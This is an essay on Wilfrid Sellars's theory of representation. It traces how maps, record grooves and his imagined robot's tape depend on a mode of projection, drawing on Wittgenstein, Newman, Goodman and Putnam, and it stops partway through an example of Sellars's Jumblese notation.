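# Mode of Projection and Parasitic Representation: Whether Maps, Records and Machine Symbols Represent Without a User

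## What a map, a record and a robot's tape have in common

In the philosophy of mind and language, a representation stands for something and presents it as being one way rather than another. Sentences, maps, photographs and thoughts are the usual examples. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a physical thing, such as a patch of ink or a pattern of firing in a brain, a representation. Correspondence alone does not seem to be enough, since almost any collection of things corresponds to almost any other under some scheme of matching. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that a physical item represents only through a mode of projection, meaning a rule, practice or mechanism that takes the item to what it represents. He also held that a map is parasitic on the people who use it, whereas a creature that makes and uses its own inner maps needs no further user.

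Sellars (1912–1989) taught at Iowa, Minnesota and Yale before moving to Pittsburgh in 1963. His stated aim was "a scientifically oriented, naturalistic realism" that would still save the appearances (quoted in *Wilfrid Sellars*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought we have two competing images of human beings. In the "manifest image" we are persons who think and act for reasons; in the "scientific image" we are complicated physical systems. Thought is hard to fit into the scientific image because thoughts are about things, and ordinary matter does not seem to be about anything. Some philosophers took this as a reason to believe in an immaterial mind (*Wilfrid Sellars*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but Sellars wanted to do without one. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation*, reads him as asking what in the scientific image corresponds to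 our ability to think about the world. He approached this question partly by looking at things much simpler than people.

### The three examples

A road map of Illinois might have a small circle for Urbana and, some way above it, a large circle for Chicago. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, take this example from Sellars's late book *Naturalism and Ontology*. The size of each circle represents the city's population, and the circles' relative positions represent the distance and direction between the cities. The ink on the paper is the vehicle, the physical item that represents. The content is what the vehicle represents together with how it represents that thing as being. This map represents Chicago as lying north of Urbana and having more people. Another map could also represent Chicago but have different content because it places the city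 somewhere else.

A map also has a user, which is whatever reads a vehicle and acts on it. The user may be a person, a device, or another part of the same system. The road map's user is the driver. Sellars pointed out that a map has no vocabulary for actions, so the road map has a mark for Chicago but none for turning right. The driver gets an instruction to head north only when she combines the map with where she is and where she wants to go. Sellars did not require anyone to make the trip. A map that stays in the glove compartment for twenty years is still a map, because a driver could use it to plan a route.

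If the printer has put Chicago south of Urbana, the map misrepresents Chicago, because it presents the city as being some way it is not. Koons and Sachs describe a traveller, Isabella, whose mental picture of the region contains the same mistake. She heads south from Urbana and does not reach Chicago, which gives her a practical reason to revise the picture. The failed journey reveals the misrepresentation but does not constitute it, since the printed map was already wrong in the shop. Whether the map is wrong also depends on how people read it, because a reader who took the top edge for south could find the same circles in their proper places.

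Sellars's second example is the wavy groove of a phonograph record. A cutting machine turns sound into the shape of the groove, and a player later turns that shape back into sound as its needle follows the groove. The groove is the vehicle and the music, with its particular pitches and rhythms, is the content. Sachs observes in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* that Ludwig Wittgenstein had already used a gramophone record in his *Tractatus*, where the record, the musical idea, the written notes and the sound waves all stand in the same depicting relation to each other. Sellars added the claim that the groove pictures nothing without the making and playing of the record.

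A record has two candidates for a user, the player and the listener. The player meets the definition because it reads the groove and does something as a result. But it converts a scratch into a click exactly as it converts the rest of the groove into music. The click, which no musician played, is an error only for a listener who takes the disc as a record of what happened in the studio. So the player is a user in a minimal sense, and misrepresentation requires a listener. Sellars called the record a "distant analogy" to the case that interested him most.

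That case is the "anthropoid robot of the future" that Sellars imagined in "Being and Being Known" (1960). It sends out high-frequency radiation, picks up the reflections, and records what it detects as marks on a tape. An essay on Sellars in the journal Glass Bead gives a sample of the notation, in which "::" stands for lightning and "::, 9, 15" for lightning at place 9 at time 15. If the tape has several entries in which thunder follows lightning a little later and a little way off, and none in which quiet follows, the robot prints the generalization that thunder always follows lightning. It cancels the generalization if a conflicting pair of entries turns up later. It also prints resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A", and it is wired to do A whenever it prints "I shall now do A". Sachs reduces the design to three steps in *In Defense of Picturing*. The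 robot detects a feature of its surroundings, changes its own state in response, and behaves differently because of the change.

The same terms apply to the robot: the marks are the vehicle, lightning at a place and time is the content, and the rest of the robot is the user. The robot can also misrepresent. Suppose a fault in the receiver makes it print "::, 9, 15" on a clear day, and one of its resolutions is to take shelter from lightning. It rolls under a bridge needlessly. It then records quiet where its generalization implied thunder, and so cancels a generalization that was true. The false mark has spoiled both its behaviour and its stock of further marks, even if no human ever looks at the tape. The click on the scratched record, by contrast, did not harm the player's later performance and counted as a mistake only when there was a listener.

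### Carrying information and representing

We can learn from things that are not representations. A tree in a temperate climate usually adds one ring a year, so a forester can tell how old a tree was by counting the rings in its stump. The rings carry information about age in the sense that their number varies reliably with the number of years. But a tree occasionally adds two rings in a year with an odd growing season, and a forester who counts 81 rings in an 80-year-old tree gets its age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the weather and the wood were bound to produce those rings, which were neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone used them to tell the tree's age.

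Koons and Sachs make the same division using a term from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A "reliable differential responder" is anything that responds in a regular way to one sort of condition and differently to another. A thermometer and a lump of iron both qualify, since iron rusts when it is wet and stays bright when it is dry. Koons and Sachs deny that responding in this way is enough for representation. To represent something, they write, "is to represent it as being somehow", and rust does not present the water as being any way. In the 1981 paper "Mental Events", Sellars required much more, holding that a state of an organism represents only if it belongs to a system of dispositions with which the organism builds maps of its surroundings and places itself and its own behaviour on them.

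The thermometer is a harder case for this division than the iron. A thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a room at 20 is wrong by the standard of the manufacturer who painted its scale and the people who consult it. Without the scale and the people, it is a column of liquid whose height depends on temperature and on whatever else affects the tube, and a physicist could explain that height fully without mentioning error. The possibility of error is therefore a useful test as long as we also ask whose error it is. A thermometer's error belongs to the people who read it, while there is at least a case for saying that an error on the robot's tape belongs to the robot.

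Brandhoff contrasts Sellars with the theories that dominated the first phase of the debate, which looked for a single natural relation, causal or informational, between an inner symbol and the object it stands for. For Sellars, no such relation could be enough by itself, because what a symbol represents depends on what the whole system does with it. In "Mental Events" he wrote that the root of the idea that a symbol represents an object is that the symbol is the focal point of "a strategy for finding" that object. On this view, a tree's rings don't represent years to the tree, even though they carry information about its age, because the tree has no strategy for finding years.

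### Two senses of "external interpreter"

People sometimes conclude from maps that a representation needs an external interpreter. This may mean that the vehicle, such as the ink on a map, needs a user outside itself, or that the whole system to which the vehicle belongs does. The first claim does not entail the second, and much of the later argument depends on which is meant.

A reel of the robot's tape lying on a shelf would guide nothing, because something outside the tape has to add marks to it, read them and respond to them. In Sellars's description, "the other components of the robot" do all of this, so the tape's user is outside the tape but inside the robot. If that is enough for the marks to represent, they need an interpreter outside the tape but not one outside the robot.

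Whether a representation needs an outside user depends, then, on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the paper road map, the user is outside it, but if it includes the driver, no third party has to read the map for her to get to Chicago with it. The boundary is harder to place for a record, because a disc and a player can fill an empty house with sound, but nothing in the house does anything further in response to the music. There is also reason to expect that some systems need no outside user. If every user needed another user before its own states could be about anything, someone would have to read the driver's thoughts before she could read her map, and that person would need a reader too.

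None of this proves that the robot is such a system. Engineers built it, and its marks may be about lightning only because they meant them to be. Sachs, in his paper on cybernetics, notes that a machine's designers know what pattern of behaviour they want and install the feedback to produce it, whereas an animal has no designer. Sellars was also cautious, putting the robot's "observations" and "inferences" in quotation marks and saying that it finds out facts about the world only "if we permitted ourselves to talk about it in human terms". Still, building the robot is different from reading its tape. If the engineers all retired, the robot would continue to use the marks it prints to shelter from storms. The tape's need for a reader does not settle whether the engineers' part in the robot's history makes the content theirs.

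### Representing without feeling

Whether the robot represents lightning is also a separate question from whether it is conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars, unlike Descartes, divided mental episodes into two kinds. Beliefs, hopes and judgments are about something, while sensations, such as feeling warm or hearing a violin, have a felt quality. He therefore faced two mind-body problems, one about thinking and one about sensing, and did not expect solving the first to solve the second. Sachs (2018), in *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’*, applies this distinction to the robot. It has no sensations and cannot hold itself to the norms that govern human reasoning. But it detects regularities, changes its own states in response and acts on the changed states, and in Sachs's view that is all it needs to count as representing them. An objection to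 this view would have to be about what the marks on the tape do, since a robot with no feelings might still have a tape that was right or wrong about the weather.

### Why the question matters for artificial intelligence

Sellars's robot was a thought experiment, but the same questions now arise about the inner states of real machines. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations and computes its output from them. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model, to recover a particular piece of information from them. Suppose a probe is given a language model's activations while the model processes the names of two cities, and it correctly identifies which city is further north nearly every time. That accuracy alone does not establish that the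 network has a map with Chicago above Urbana.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether that follows. The network may use the activations as the robot uses its tape, with later stages of the computation reading them and its answers about geography depending on them. Or the activations may be more like tree rings, which only outside observers read. They would then vary reliably with latitude but be a map only for the researchers with the probe. The probe's success shows that a user outside the network can extract the information, but not whether anything inside the network does. Even if something inside does, a sceptic may still hold that the network as a whole is about cities only because people wrote the sentences it learned from and read the sentences it produces.

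## What a mode of projection is, and why likeness is not enough

The word "projection" comes from geometry. When a lamp throws the shadow of a wire frame onto a wall, straight lines from the lamp match each point of the frame to a point of the shadow. Moving the lamp or tilting the wall changes the shadow, so a person who sees only the shadow cannot work out the shape of the frame without knowing where the lamp stood. Mapmakers can likewise flatten the globe in many ways, so a navigator who measures a course on a chart has to know which one the mapmaker used. Wittgenstein extended the word from shadows and charts to sentences and musical scores.

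### The gramophone record in the *Tractatus*

Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, treated a sentence as a picture of a possible state of affairs. Its words stand for things, and the way the words combine represents the things as combining in that way. He distinguished the propositional sign, which is the ink or sound, from the proposition, which is the sign "in its projective relation to the world". A proposition includes the possibility of the state of affairs but not the state of affairs itself, so it can be false. "Chicago lies south of Urbana" makes sense even though Chicago is north of Urbana, because anyone who can project the words onto Illinois knows what arrangement would make them true.

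Wittgenstein also compared a picture to a ruler held against an object. The ruler touches the object at its graduation marks, and a picture touches reality through the pairings between its elements and the things they stand for, which he called its "feelers". He counted these pairings as part of the picture, so on his view ink on paper without them is not a picture.

The record, score, musical thought and sound waves in Wittgenstein's gramophone example look nothing like one another, yet he held that they share a structure and that their similarity lies in rules for deriving one from another. A musician uses one rule to read the symphony out of the score. Someone could use another to reconstruct the symphony from the line on the record, and then use the first rule to write out the score again. He called such a rule the "law of projection". It has to cover details that look like exceptions.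 A sharp sign, for example, is not a note, but it helps picture the music by changing how the pianist reads the note beside it. Sellars later built his own notion of picturing on this passage, and O'Shea, in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, describes Sellars's picturing as a relation between two relational patterns.

Wittgenstein is less clear about what does the projecting. In the remarks on music, a rule does it, and a machine can carry out the rule for the record. Earlier in the book, however, he wrote that the method of projection is "the thinking of the sense of the proposition", which suggests that a person has to think the sense of the written marks, and a gramophone does not think. Since he also described a thought as a picture, the remark raises the question of what projects the thought.

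### Isomorphism, a groove and a strip map

Mathematicians have an exact term for shared structure. Take a set A of items with a relation R among them, and a set B with a relation R′. Let f match each member of A with exactly one member of B, leaving none over on either side. Then f is an isomorphism if, for every a and b in A,

R(a, b) holds exactly when R′(f(a), f(b)) holds.

The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrated the definition with a group of people, some of whom know each other. In a drawing of the group, each person is a dot, and a line joins the dots of any two people who know each other. If there are four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others, the drawing is a ring of four dots. A line of ink is nothing like knowing someone, but the definition requires only that a line join two dots exactly when those two people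 know each other.

One vehicle can be isomorphic to several things at once, as a record groove shows. On a turntable running at 33⅓ revolutions per minute, or 5/9 of a turn per second, a stretch of groove with 792 undulations per turn gives a tone of 440 Hz, the A to which orchestras tune. At 45 revolutions per minute, or 3/4 of a turn per second, the same stretch gives 594 Hz, a little above the next D. Every other pitch also rises by a factor of 1.35, so the intervals between the notes stay the same. A three-minute song lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds at the faster speed.

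The groove is isomorphic to both performances. At either speed, a stretch with more undulations per turn gives a higher note. Nothing in the shape of the vinyl determines whether the groove pictures 440 Hz or 594 Hz, so that depends on the player. The cutting machine turned at 33⅓, which is a sensible reason to say that the groove pictures 440 Hz, but this is a fact about how the groove was made, not about its shape. The speed printed on the label doesn't settle the matter by itself either, since it is an instruction that whoever sets the speed has to be able to read.

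A map can leave the same kind of choice open. Imagine a paper strip that shows three villages along a road, with marks 1, 2 and 4 cm from the left edge. On a linear scale each centimetre might stand for 2 km, so that a mark at x cm stands for a village 2x km along the road. On a logarithmic scale each further centimetre might double the distance, so that the same mark stands for a village 2ˣ km along. (The edge then stands for a point 1 km out, because a logarithmic scale has no place for zero.)

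| Mark | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2 km | 2 km |
| 2 cm | 4 km | 4 km |
| 4 cm | 8 km | 16 km |

Both scales preserve order, since a mark further along the paper stands for a village further along the road. But the relation "twice as far from the edge" corresponds to "twice as many kilometres" on the linear scale and to "the square of the number of kilometres" on the logarithmic scale, since 4 is the square of 2 and 16 is the square of 4. Each scale therefore gives an isomorphism, with a different R′.

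A traveller who checked the strip at the first two villages would not learn whether its scale was linear or logarithmic. If she reached the third village at 16 km, the strip could be either an accurate logarithmic map or an inaccurate linear one. Whether it misrepresents the road depends on its mode of projection, which she cannot discover by comparing the ink with the road.

### Why structure is cheap

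The groove and the strip each allowed two sensible projections. Newman's argument greatly increases the number of possible projections. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from someone's description. He objected that if nobody can specify the relation that generates the structure, the claim that the world has that structure under some relation or other is almost empty.

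An example with four marks and four towns shows why likeness is not enough. Suppose the marks stand in a row, with the relation "is to the left of", and the towns are Peoria, Bloomington, Urbana and Danville in Illinois. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match each mark with a different town. One of them matches the marks, from left to right, with the towns from west to east, so that "is to the left of" corresponds to "is west of".

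"Is west of" does not fit any of the other 23 matchings, such as the one that runs Urbana, Peoria, Danville, Bloomington. But for each one it is easy to define a relation Q that does. Q holds between two towns exactly when the first town's mark is to the left of the second's. In this example, Q holds between Urbana and each of the other three, between Peoria and both Danville and Bloomington, and between Danville and Bloomington. The row of marks is isomorphic to the towns under Q because we defined Q to make it so.

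The recipe works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. So if no relation is specified, saying that the towns share the structure of the marks means only that there are four towns. Wittgenstein had required a proposition to have exactly as many distinguishable parts as the situation it represents. Newman's argument implies that once the numbers agree, a common structure is guaranteed, unless something has already fixed which relation among the towns matters.

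Even if we exclude Q as a sham, real relations with the right structure are easy to find. Newman called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he considered a rule that would admit only "real" relations. In his example, there are four objects named a, α, β and γ, and the structure requires that the first be related to each of the others and that no other pairs be related. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with exactly that structure. For the Illinois towns, the matching in the order Bloomington, Danville, Peoria, Urbana gives the relation "comes earlier in the alphabet", which every atlas index uses.

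Russell's defender then has to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman thought this was impossible for events nobody perceives. All we know about the rival relations among such events is which events they hold between, so we have no basis for comparing the relations' importance.

Newman's argument is less damaging to maps than to Russell's claims about unperceived events, because a driver can say which relation she has in mind. Newman agreed that a claim about structure is substantial once it concerns a definite relation, so a map can still have content. But his argument shows that isomorphism gives a map content only after something has settled both the matching f and the relation R′. A mode of projection does this. Philosophers have used a similar argument about matching physical states with the steps of a computation.

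### Resemblance and the ant

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that even pictures do not represent things just by looking like them. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* set out one of his arguments, which is that resemblance is symmetrical and representation is not. If a map resembles Illinois, then Illinois resembles the map to the same degree, but Illinois does not represent the map. Paintings also resemble other paintings more than they resemble anything else. Two copies of a road map are almost indistinguishable, but neither is a map of the other.

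Isomorphism is also symmetrical, since the matching f can be reversed. Wittgenstein's record, score and sound waves all stand in the pictorial relation "to one another", so this relation alone does not show whether the groove pictures the sound or the sound pictures the groove. The direction seems to come from use. People normally use the groove to reproduce the sound, but a restorer who listens for clicks to find scratches uses the sound to learn about the groove.

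Goodman also objected that anything resembles anything else in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he did not deny that a picture resembles its subject, but held that the system of correlation in use determines which resemblances matter and which features of the vehicle matter. In one of his examples, a line in a drawing by Hokusai might have the same shape as the trace of an electrocardiogram. A doctor reads only the distances of the trace from its starting point, whereas in the drawing the line's thickness, colour and contrast with the paper also matter.

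Goodman says little about why a system correlates a picture with one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this criticism and notes that the omission was deliberate. Goodman thought the answer lay in habit, which he called "entrenchment", and left its history to historians and anthropologists. Critics who prefer a perceptual theory say that a picture depicts a dog because competent viewers see a dog in it. This explains more than habit does about why dog pictures don't look like cat pictures. But the perceptual theory also needs a viewer, so it does not make likeness sufficient.

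Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, gave an example of likeness with neither a viewer nor an artist's intention. In the example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* retells, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Few people would say that the ant has represented Churchill. One reason to agree with them is that if the line makes the nose too long, the ant has not got Churchill's nose wrong, because it was not drawing a nose. The line also looks just as much like an actor made up to play Churchill, and nothing about the ant or the sand makes it a picture of the prime minister rather than the actor. A tourist who photographs the line and prints it as a caricature of Churchill does make it a picture of him, and people can then criticize the nose.

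### Whether causes can narrow the choice

Putnam concluded that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links them. Churchill had no effect on the ant's path, so on this view the line does not refer to him. The same idea offers a better answer to Newman's puzzle than the appeal to "real" relations did. Perhaps the only relations that count are those that helped produce the vehicle. If a surveyor placed the four marks by measuring longitude, then "is west of" helped determine where they went, while the alphabet and Q did not. Newman himself suggested that Russell needed something of this kind, a relation of "causal proximity" between events, which we know directly and not just by its structure.

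A causal requirement is probably right, and it rules out most of the absurd projections, but it leaves some ordinary ones. The four towns, from west to east, are also in order of population, from largest to smallest. A clerk working from a census could therefore have drawn the same row as the surveyor, with the same marks matched to the same towns, and his row would have represented population. The history of the marks distinguishes these two cases. But suppose a driver finds the surveyor's row, takes it for the clerk's, and successfully uses it to choose the town most likely to have a large hospital. The row's history is a reason to read it as showing longitude, and her use of it is a reason to read it as showing population. Both are causal facts, so requiring a causal connection does not determine which of them fixes the content.

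Causal histories also have many stages. A singer sets the air moving, the air moves the microphone's diaphragm, the resulting current drives the cutter, and the cutter shapes the groove. The pattern in the groove matches, and is causally connected to, the pattern at every stage. Listeners take the groove as a record of the singer, but an engineer testing the microphone may take it as a record of the current, because they are using the disc for different purposes.

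A causal account of representation has the most trouble with error. If a groove represented whatever shaped it, the scratched part of a record would correctly represent the scratch. We can call the resulting click a mistake only if the groove is supposed to represent some of its causes and not others, and causation alone doesn't determine which. Tree rings also have the right causal history, and in a tree that grows one ring a year they are isomorphic to its lifetime, but they could not be accurate or inaccurate until a forester used them.

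### The cube, the arrow and the signpost

Wittgenstein returned to projection in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Many readers see this book as a rejection of the picture theory. Kristóf Nyíri argues for more continuity, citing Anthony Kenny's 1973 judgement that the theory needed supplementing and was not simply false. The discussion of the cube partly supports them, because Wittgenstein asks there what having a method of projection amounts to, without denying that pictures have one.

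Suppose someone hears the word "cube", a drawing of a cube comes to mind, and he points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. Although he seems to be misapplying the drawing, Wittgenstein answered that it is easy to imagine a method of projection by which it fits the prism. He did not spell one out, but a carpenter's workshop could supply one. Sawing a cube in half along the diagonal of one face makes two triangular prisms, and the workshop might use a drawing of the uncut cube to order one of the halves. An apprentice who fetched a whole cube would then have misread the drawing. In Wittgenstein's view, the picture of the cube suggests its usual application but does not force it on anyone, so we are under "a psychological, not a logical, compulsion". Another of his pictures seems to represent an old man climbing a steep path with a stick. It could equally well represent a man sliding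 downhill in that position, and Wittgenstein remarked that a Martian might describe it that way.

Adding the method of projection to a picture does not fix how the picture is applied. Wittgenstein imagined a diagram of two cubes with lines joining their corners, but people can apply that diagram in different ways too, just as a driver has to know how to read the legend on her map. He added that it makes no difference whether the picture is in someone's imagination or on a table in front of him. We judge which method a person has in mind partly by the picture and partly by what he goes on to do with it.

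This leads to a regress. Suppose that a vehicle represents only under a rule of projection, and that a user can have that rule only through a second vehicle that expresses it, such as a legend or a mental diagram. The second vehicle then needs its own rule, which needs a third vehicle, and so on. Wittgenstein wrote that each interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If every rule needed interpreting, any action could be interpreted as both following and breaking it, so nothing would count as following it correctly. Since drivers do get to Chicago, some step must work without a further interpretation. Wittgenstein concluded that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what people call obeying or breaking the rule in actual cases.

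Wittgenstein thought that an arrow, for example, points "only in the application that a living being makes of it". But he denied that only something in the mind can point, or that pointing is a trick only a soul could perform. People learn to walk in the direction of the head, and there is a custom of using arrows that way.

### A rule, a practice or a mechanism

The phrase "mode of projection" can therefore mean three different things, and Sellars's claim about maps changes depending on which is meant. First, it may mean a rule that someone grasps. The driver knows that the top of the sheet is north and how many miles go to the inch, and she can state both. This reading makes misrepresentation easy to understand, since the rule determines where the mark for Chicago should be. But it also restricts representation to users who understand rules, so the marks on a robot's tape would represent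 lightning only for engineers who knew the notation. And if understanding a rule always meant having another representation of it, the regress would begin again.

If projection is a practice, it consists in what people regularly do with a kind of vehicle, together with their training in it and their correction of one another. This reading is closest to the later Wittgenstein. He said that a person goes by a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts, and he distinguished obeying a rule from merely thinking that one is obeying it. He also imagined two people who yell and stamp their feet in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. The translation gives an isomorphism, but he doubted that we would have any right to call what they are doing a game. A practice stops the regress because people eventually run out of justifications and simply act as they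 have learned to. This account is harder to apply to users that belong to no community. Wittgenstein did not think there could be a rule that only one person ever obeyed, and only once, and it is unclear whether anything a solitary robot does could count as a custom.

Projection may instead be a working mechanism. A record player turns the groove into sound without using a legend, so no regress arises. Wittgenstein was willing to compare a person learning German to a mechanism that someone adjusts until it reacts to the right signals. He allowed that, for some purposes, it might not matter whether the person had learned the language or had been born responding that way. But he did not equate what a sign means with what it causes. If someone says "Milk me sugar" and the other person stares and gapes, that reaction does not make the words an order to stare and gape.

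A worn turntable illustrates the same objection. If its belt slips and the disc turns at 32 revolutions per minute instead of 33⅓, a groove with 792 undulations per turn gives about 422 Hz. If the mode of projection is whatever the mechanism actually does, then on this player the groove pictures a tone of 422 Hz, and there is no error. Calling the player slow requires a standard for how it ought to run. Wittgenstein drew the same distinction between a machine as a symbol of a certain movement and the actual machine, whose parts may bend, break off or melt. For a record player, the standard comes from the manufacturer and the listeners. It is less obvious that a machine must always get its standard from people, since a faulty receiver that sends a robot under a bridge on a clear day interferes with what the robot itself is doing.

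## The robot's tape: Sellars's argument of 1960

Sellars's robot reads its tape mechanically and has no legend to consult. He introduced it in "Being and Being Known", published in 1960 in the proceedings of the American Catholic Philosophical Association, while arguing with the followers of Thomas Aquinas. The Thomists held that a mind knows a thing by taking on its form. A horse has its form in flesh and bone, and someone thinking about horses has the same form in her intellect without becoming a horse. They inferred that the intellect receives forms in a special, immaterial way and must therefore be immaterial itself. According to *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars* (2023), Sellars agreed that the knower and the known are isomorphic but rejected the Thomist account of this isomorphism.

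Sellars also thought the Thomists had seen, as Descartes and the early British and American realists had not, that thoughts about different things must differ in themselves, in ways that correspond systematically to differences between those things. On the rival view, a thought about lightning and a thought about thunder differ only in what they are related to. A tape meets Sellars's requirement, since its mark for lightning already differs from its mark for thunder as a piece of print.

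Sellars modelled the isomorphism on sensation. When we call a sensation triangular, he argued, we use the word in a derivative sense, for the kind of sensation that triangular objects cause. Sensations of different shapes have to be related to one another as the shapes are, but the sensation of a triangle need not share a form with the triangle. Sellars then claimed that there is likewise "an isomorphism in the real order between the developed intellect and the world", where the "real order" is nature considered as a system of causes and effects. He used the robot to describe such an isomorphism in something that nobody would think had an immaterial intellect.

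### From the flash to the bridge

Suppose the first number after a mark counts kilometres along a road, and the second counts three-second intervals, roughly the time sound takes to travel a kilometre. The robot is at kilometre 10. Its sensors detect its own "body" as well as its surroundings, so the tape has entries for both the robot and a bridge at kilometre 12.

When lightning strikes at kilometre 9, the sensors send a signal through the wiring to the printer, which puts "::, 9, 15" on the tape. So far the robot has only responded to its surroundings, as a thermometer does.

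The tape already has lightning at 2, 4 with thunder at 3, 5, and lightning at 6, 8 with thunder at 7, 9. It never pairs lightning with "peace", Sellars's word for the quiet alternative. The robot has therefore printed the generalization that whenever there is lightning at p, t, there is thunder at p + 1, t + 1. From this generalization and the new entry, it deduces and prints that there is thunder at 10, 16.

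The thunder has not yet reached kilometre 10, so it cannot have caused the entry. This is a problem for a requirement Sellars set later in the 1960s, in a passage Sachs quotes, that a picture be "brought about by the objects pictured". But earlier thunder helped bring about the generalization that produced the new entry. The requirement is reasonable if it applies to the tape as a whole and not to each entry separately.

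Marks also lead to movement. Suppose one of the robot's resolutions is "Whenever I am within two kilometres of lightning, I shall go to the nearest bridge". The entries for the flash and for the robot's own position satisfy the condition, so the robot prints "I shall now go to the nearest bridge", and its motors start. The wiring makes the robot carry out this line without needing another line on the tape, so Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations never starts.

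Moving changes what the sensors pick up. New entries record the robot at kilometre 11 and then at 12, where the motors stop. Meanwhile the sensors have recorded either thunder at 10, 16, which leaves the generalization in place, or peace, in which case the wiring cancels it. The "::" has now affected where the robot is, what it will record next, and what it will infer from the next flash.

### The argument for a method of projection

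Sellars drew his conclusion about the tape in one short paragraph. Its steps are these:

1. The patterns on the tape correspond to things and events in the robot's environment.
2. They do not picture the environment merely by being patterns on the tape.
3. Like the groove of a record, which pictures music only given the procedures for making and playing it, they picture only with a method of projection.
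4. The rest of the robot supplies this method, through the way its parts add to the patterns, scan them and respond to them.
5. The tape is therefore a map "only by virtue of the physical habitus of the robot", meaning its settled ways of working, which depend in the end on its wiring.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that correspondence is not enough for picturing, which Newman's argument already supports. Koons and Sachs argue that the robot's activity of moving about, detecting things and marking its tape singles out one matching from the many possible ones. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, gives an absurd case that this rules out. A college football team's wins and losses might happen to be isomorphic to the growth of a tree in Cleveland, but they would not picture the tree.

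We can test the claim that the rest of the robot supplies the method by changing the rest of the robot. If we put the same tape into a second robot, whose wiring treats the first number as the time and the second as the place, "::, 9, 15" pictures lightning at kilometre 15 at time 9, and the robot may go to a different bridge. If instead the engineers' manual for the first robot has a misprint that lists "::" as the mark for hail, the robot still prints "::" when lightning strikes, expects thunder and takes shelter. On Sellars's account, the mark still pictures lightning and the manual is wrong.

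The tape's user is therefore the robot, not its engineers. The engineers designed the wiring, and the tape would not exist without them, but the method of projection is the operation of the wiring, not their understanding of it.

The comparison with the record is looser than it appears in the numbered steps. A player turns the groove back into the music it pictures, but nothing in the robot turns "::" back into lightning. Akagi describes the projection as running from the information on the tape to the robot's intelligent behaviour, and taking shelter under a bridge is nothing like a flash. The groove and the tape each depend on one process that makes the marks and another that uses them. This similarity makes it plausible that the tape needs a method of projection, but does not show that a robot can supply one by itself. Evidence for that has to come from the robot's own cycle of marks and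 movements.

### Picturing and signifying

Sellars called the relation between the tape and the environment "picturing", and distinguished it from "signifying", or meaning in the ordinary sense. He thought we use the statement "In German, 'Mensch' signifies man" to tell an English speaker that "Mensch" does in German what "man" does in English. He denied that the statement reports a relation between the German word and something else, such as all human beings or humanity, although it seems to. He later invented a special kind of quotation mark for such statements, so that •man• names any word, in any language, that has the role "man" has in English. The statement then becomes "'Mensch's are •man•s".

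As Akagi explains, a word's role consists of three kinds of transition. People move from the world into language when they see lightning and say so, from one sentence to another when they infer that thunder will follow, and from language into action when they decide to go indoors and do so. Two words seldom match exactly, so whether they have the same role depends partly on why we are asking. Sellars thought we might still count "oder" as an •or• for some purposes, even if Germans used "oder" only to allow both alternatives and we used "or" only to exclude one.

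The two kinds of statement about the robot therefore concern different things. "'::' pictures lightning" relates a mark to flashes in the sky, and it could be true even if no language had a word for lightning. "'::' signifies lightning" compares the robot's notation with English. Someone has to make this comparison, but she cannot choose its result, which depends on how the robot uses the mark.

Sellars held that picturing is a precondition of signifying. In his terms, the isomorphism between the robot's electronics and its environment is a "presupposition" of the one between "robotese" and our own language. Sachs explains this by considering how we would write a translation manual for the robot. We would have to notice what it was responding to in our shared surroundings, sort its states by their causes and effects, and compare them with our own concepts. If the robot printed "::" at random,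 or printed it and did nothing with it, we would find no role to compare with that of "lightning".

Picturing can be a precondition of meaning without being sufficient for it. A much simpler robot might have marks that picture lightning but have too few connections with other marks to be worth translating. Some meaningful marks also picture nothing. The robot's "whenever" has a role like that of our word, but nothing in the sky corresponds to it. Sachs makes the same point about abstract and theoretical terms, which do not themselves picture, although the system may need them to picture other things. The generalization about thunder works the same way, since it helps the robot add entries for particular claps of thunder. So the precondition applies to a language as a whole. Some of its sentences must picture something if any of them are to mean anything about the world.

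Sellars used the distinction between picturing and signifying to explain where he thought the Thomists had gone wrong. If signifying is the same kind of relation as picturing, there should be something that a general word such as "lightning" is related to, and this seems to be the nature that all flashes of lightning share. No physical process connects anyone with such a nature, so the connection seems immaterial. Once we separate the two notions, the real relation is picturing, which is physical, and a statement about what a word means compares it with another word. This removes one reason for thinking that the intellect could not be the brain, though it does not prove that it is.

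### How Jumblese makes a sentence work like a map

An English sentence does not look much like a map. "The red tomato is on the brown table" has separate words for being red and for being on something, and it is tempting to ask which objects these words stand for. Sellars was a nominalist, meaning that he believed in particular things such as tomatoes but not in a further object called redness. In writings from 1962 on, he described a notation that he called Jumblese, which has names but no predicates. The style of a name and its position do the work that predicates do in English. Koons and Sachs give an example in which bold type shows that a thing is red, italics show that it is brown, and one name above another shows that the first thing is on top of the second:

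**tomato**  
*table*

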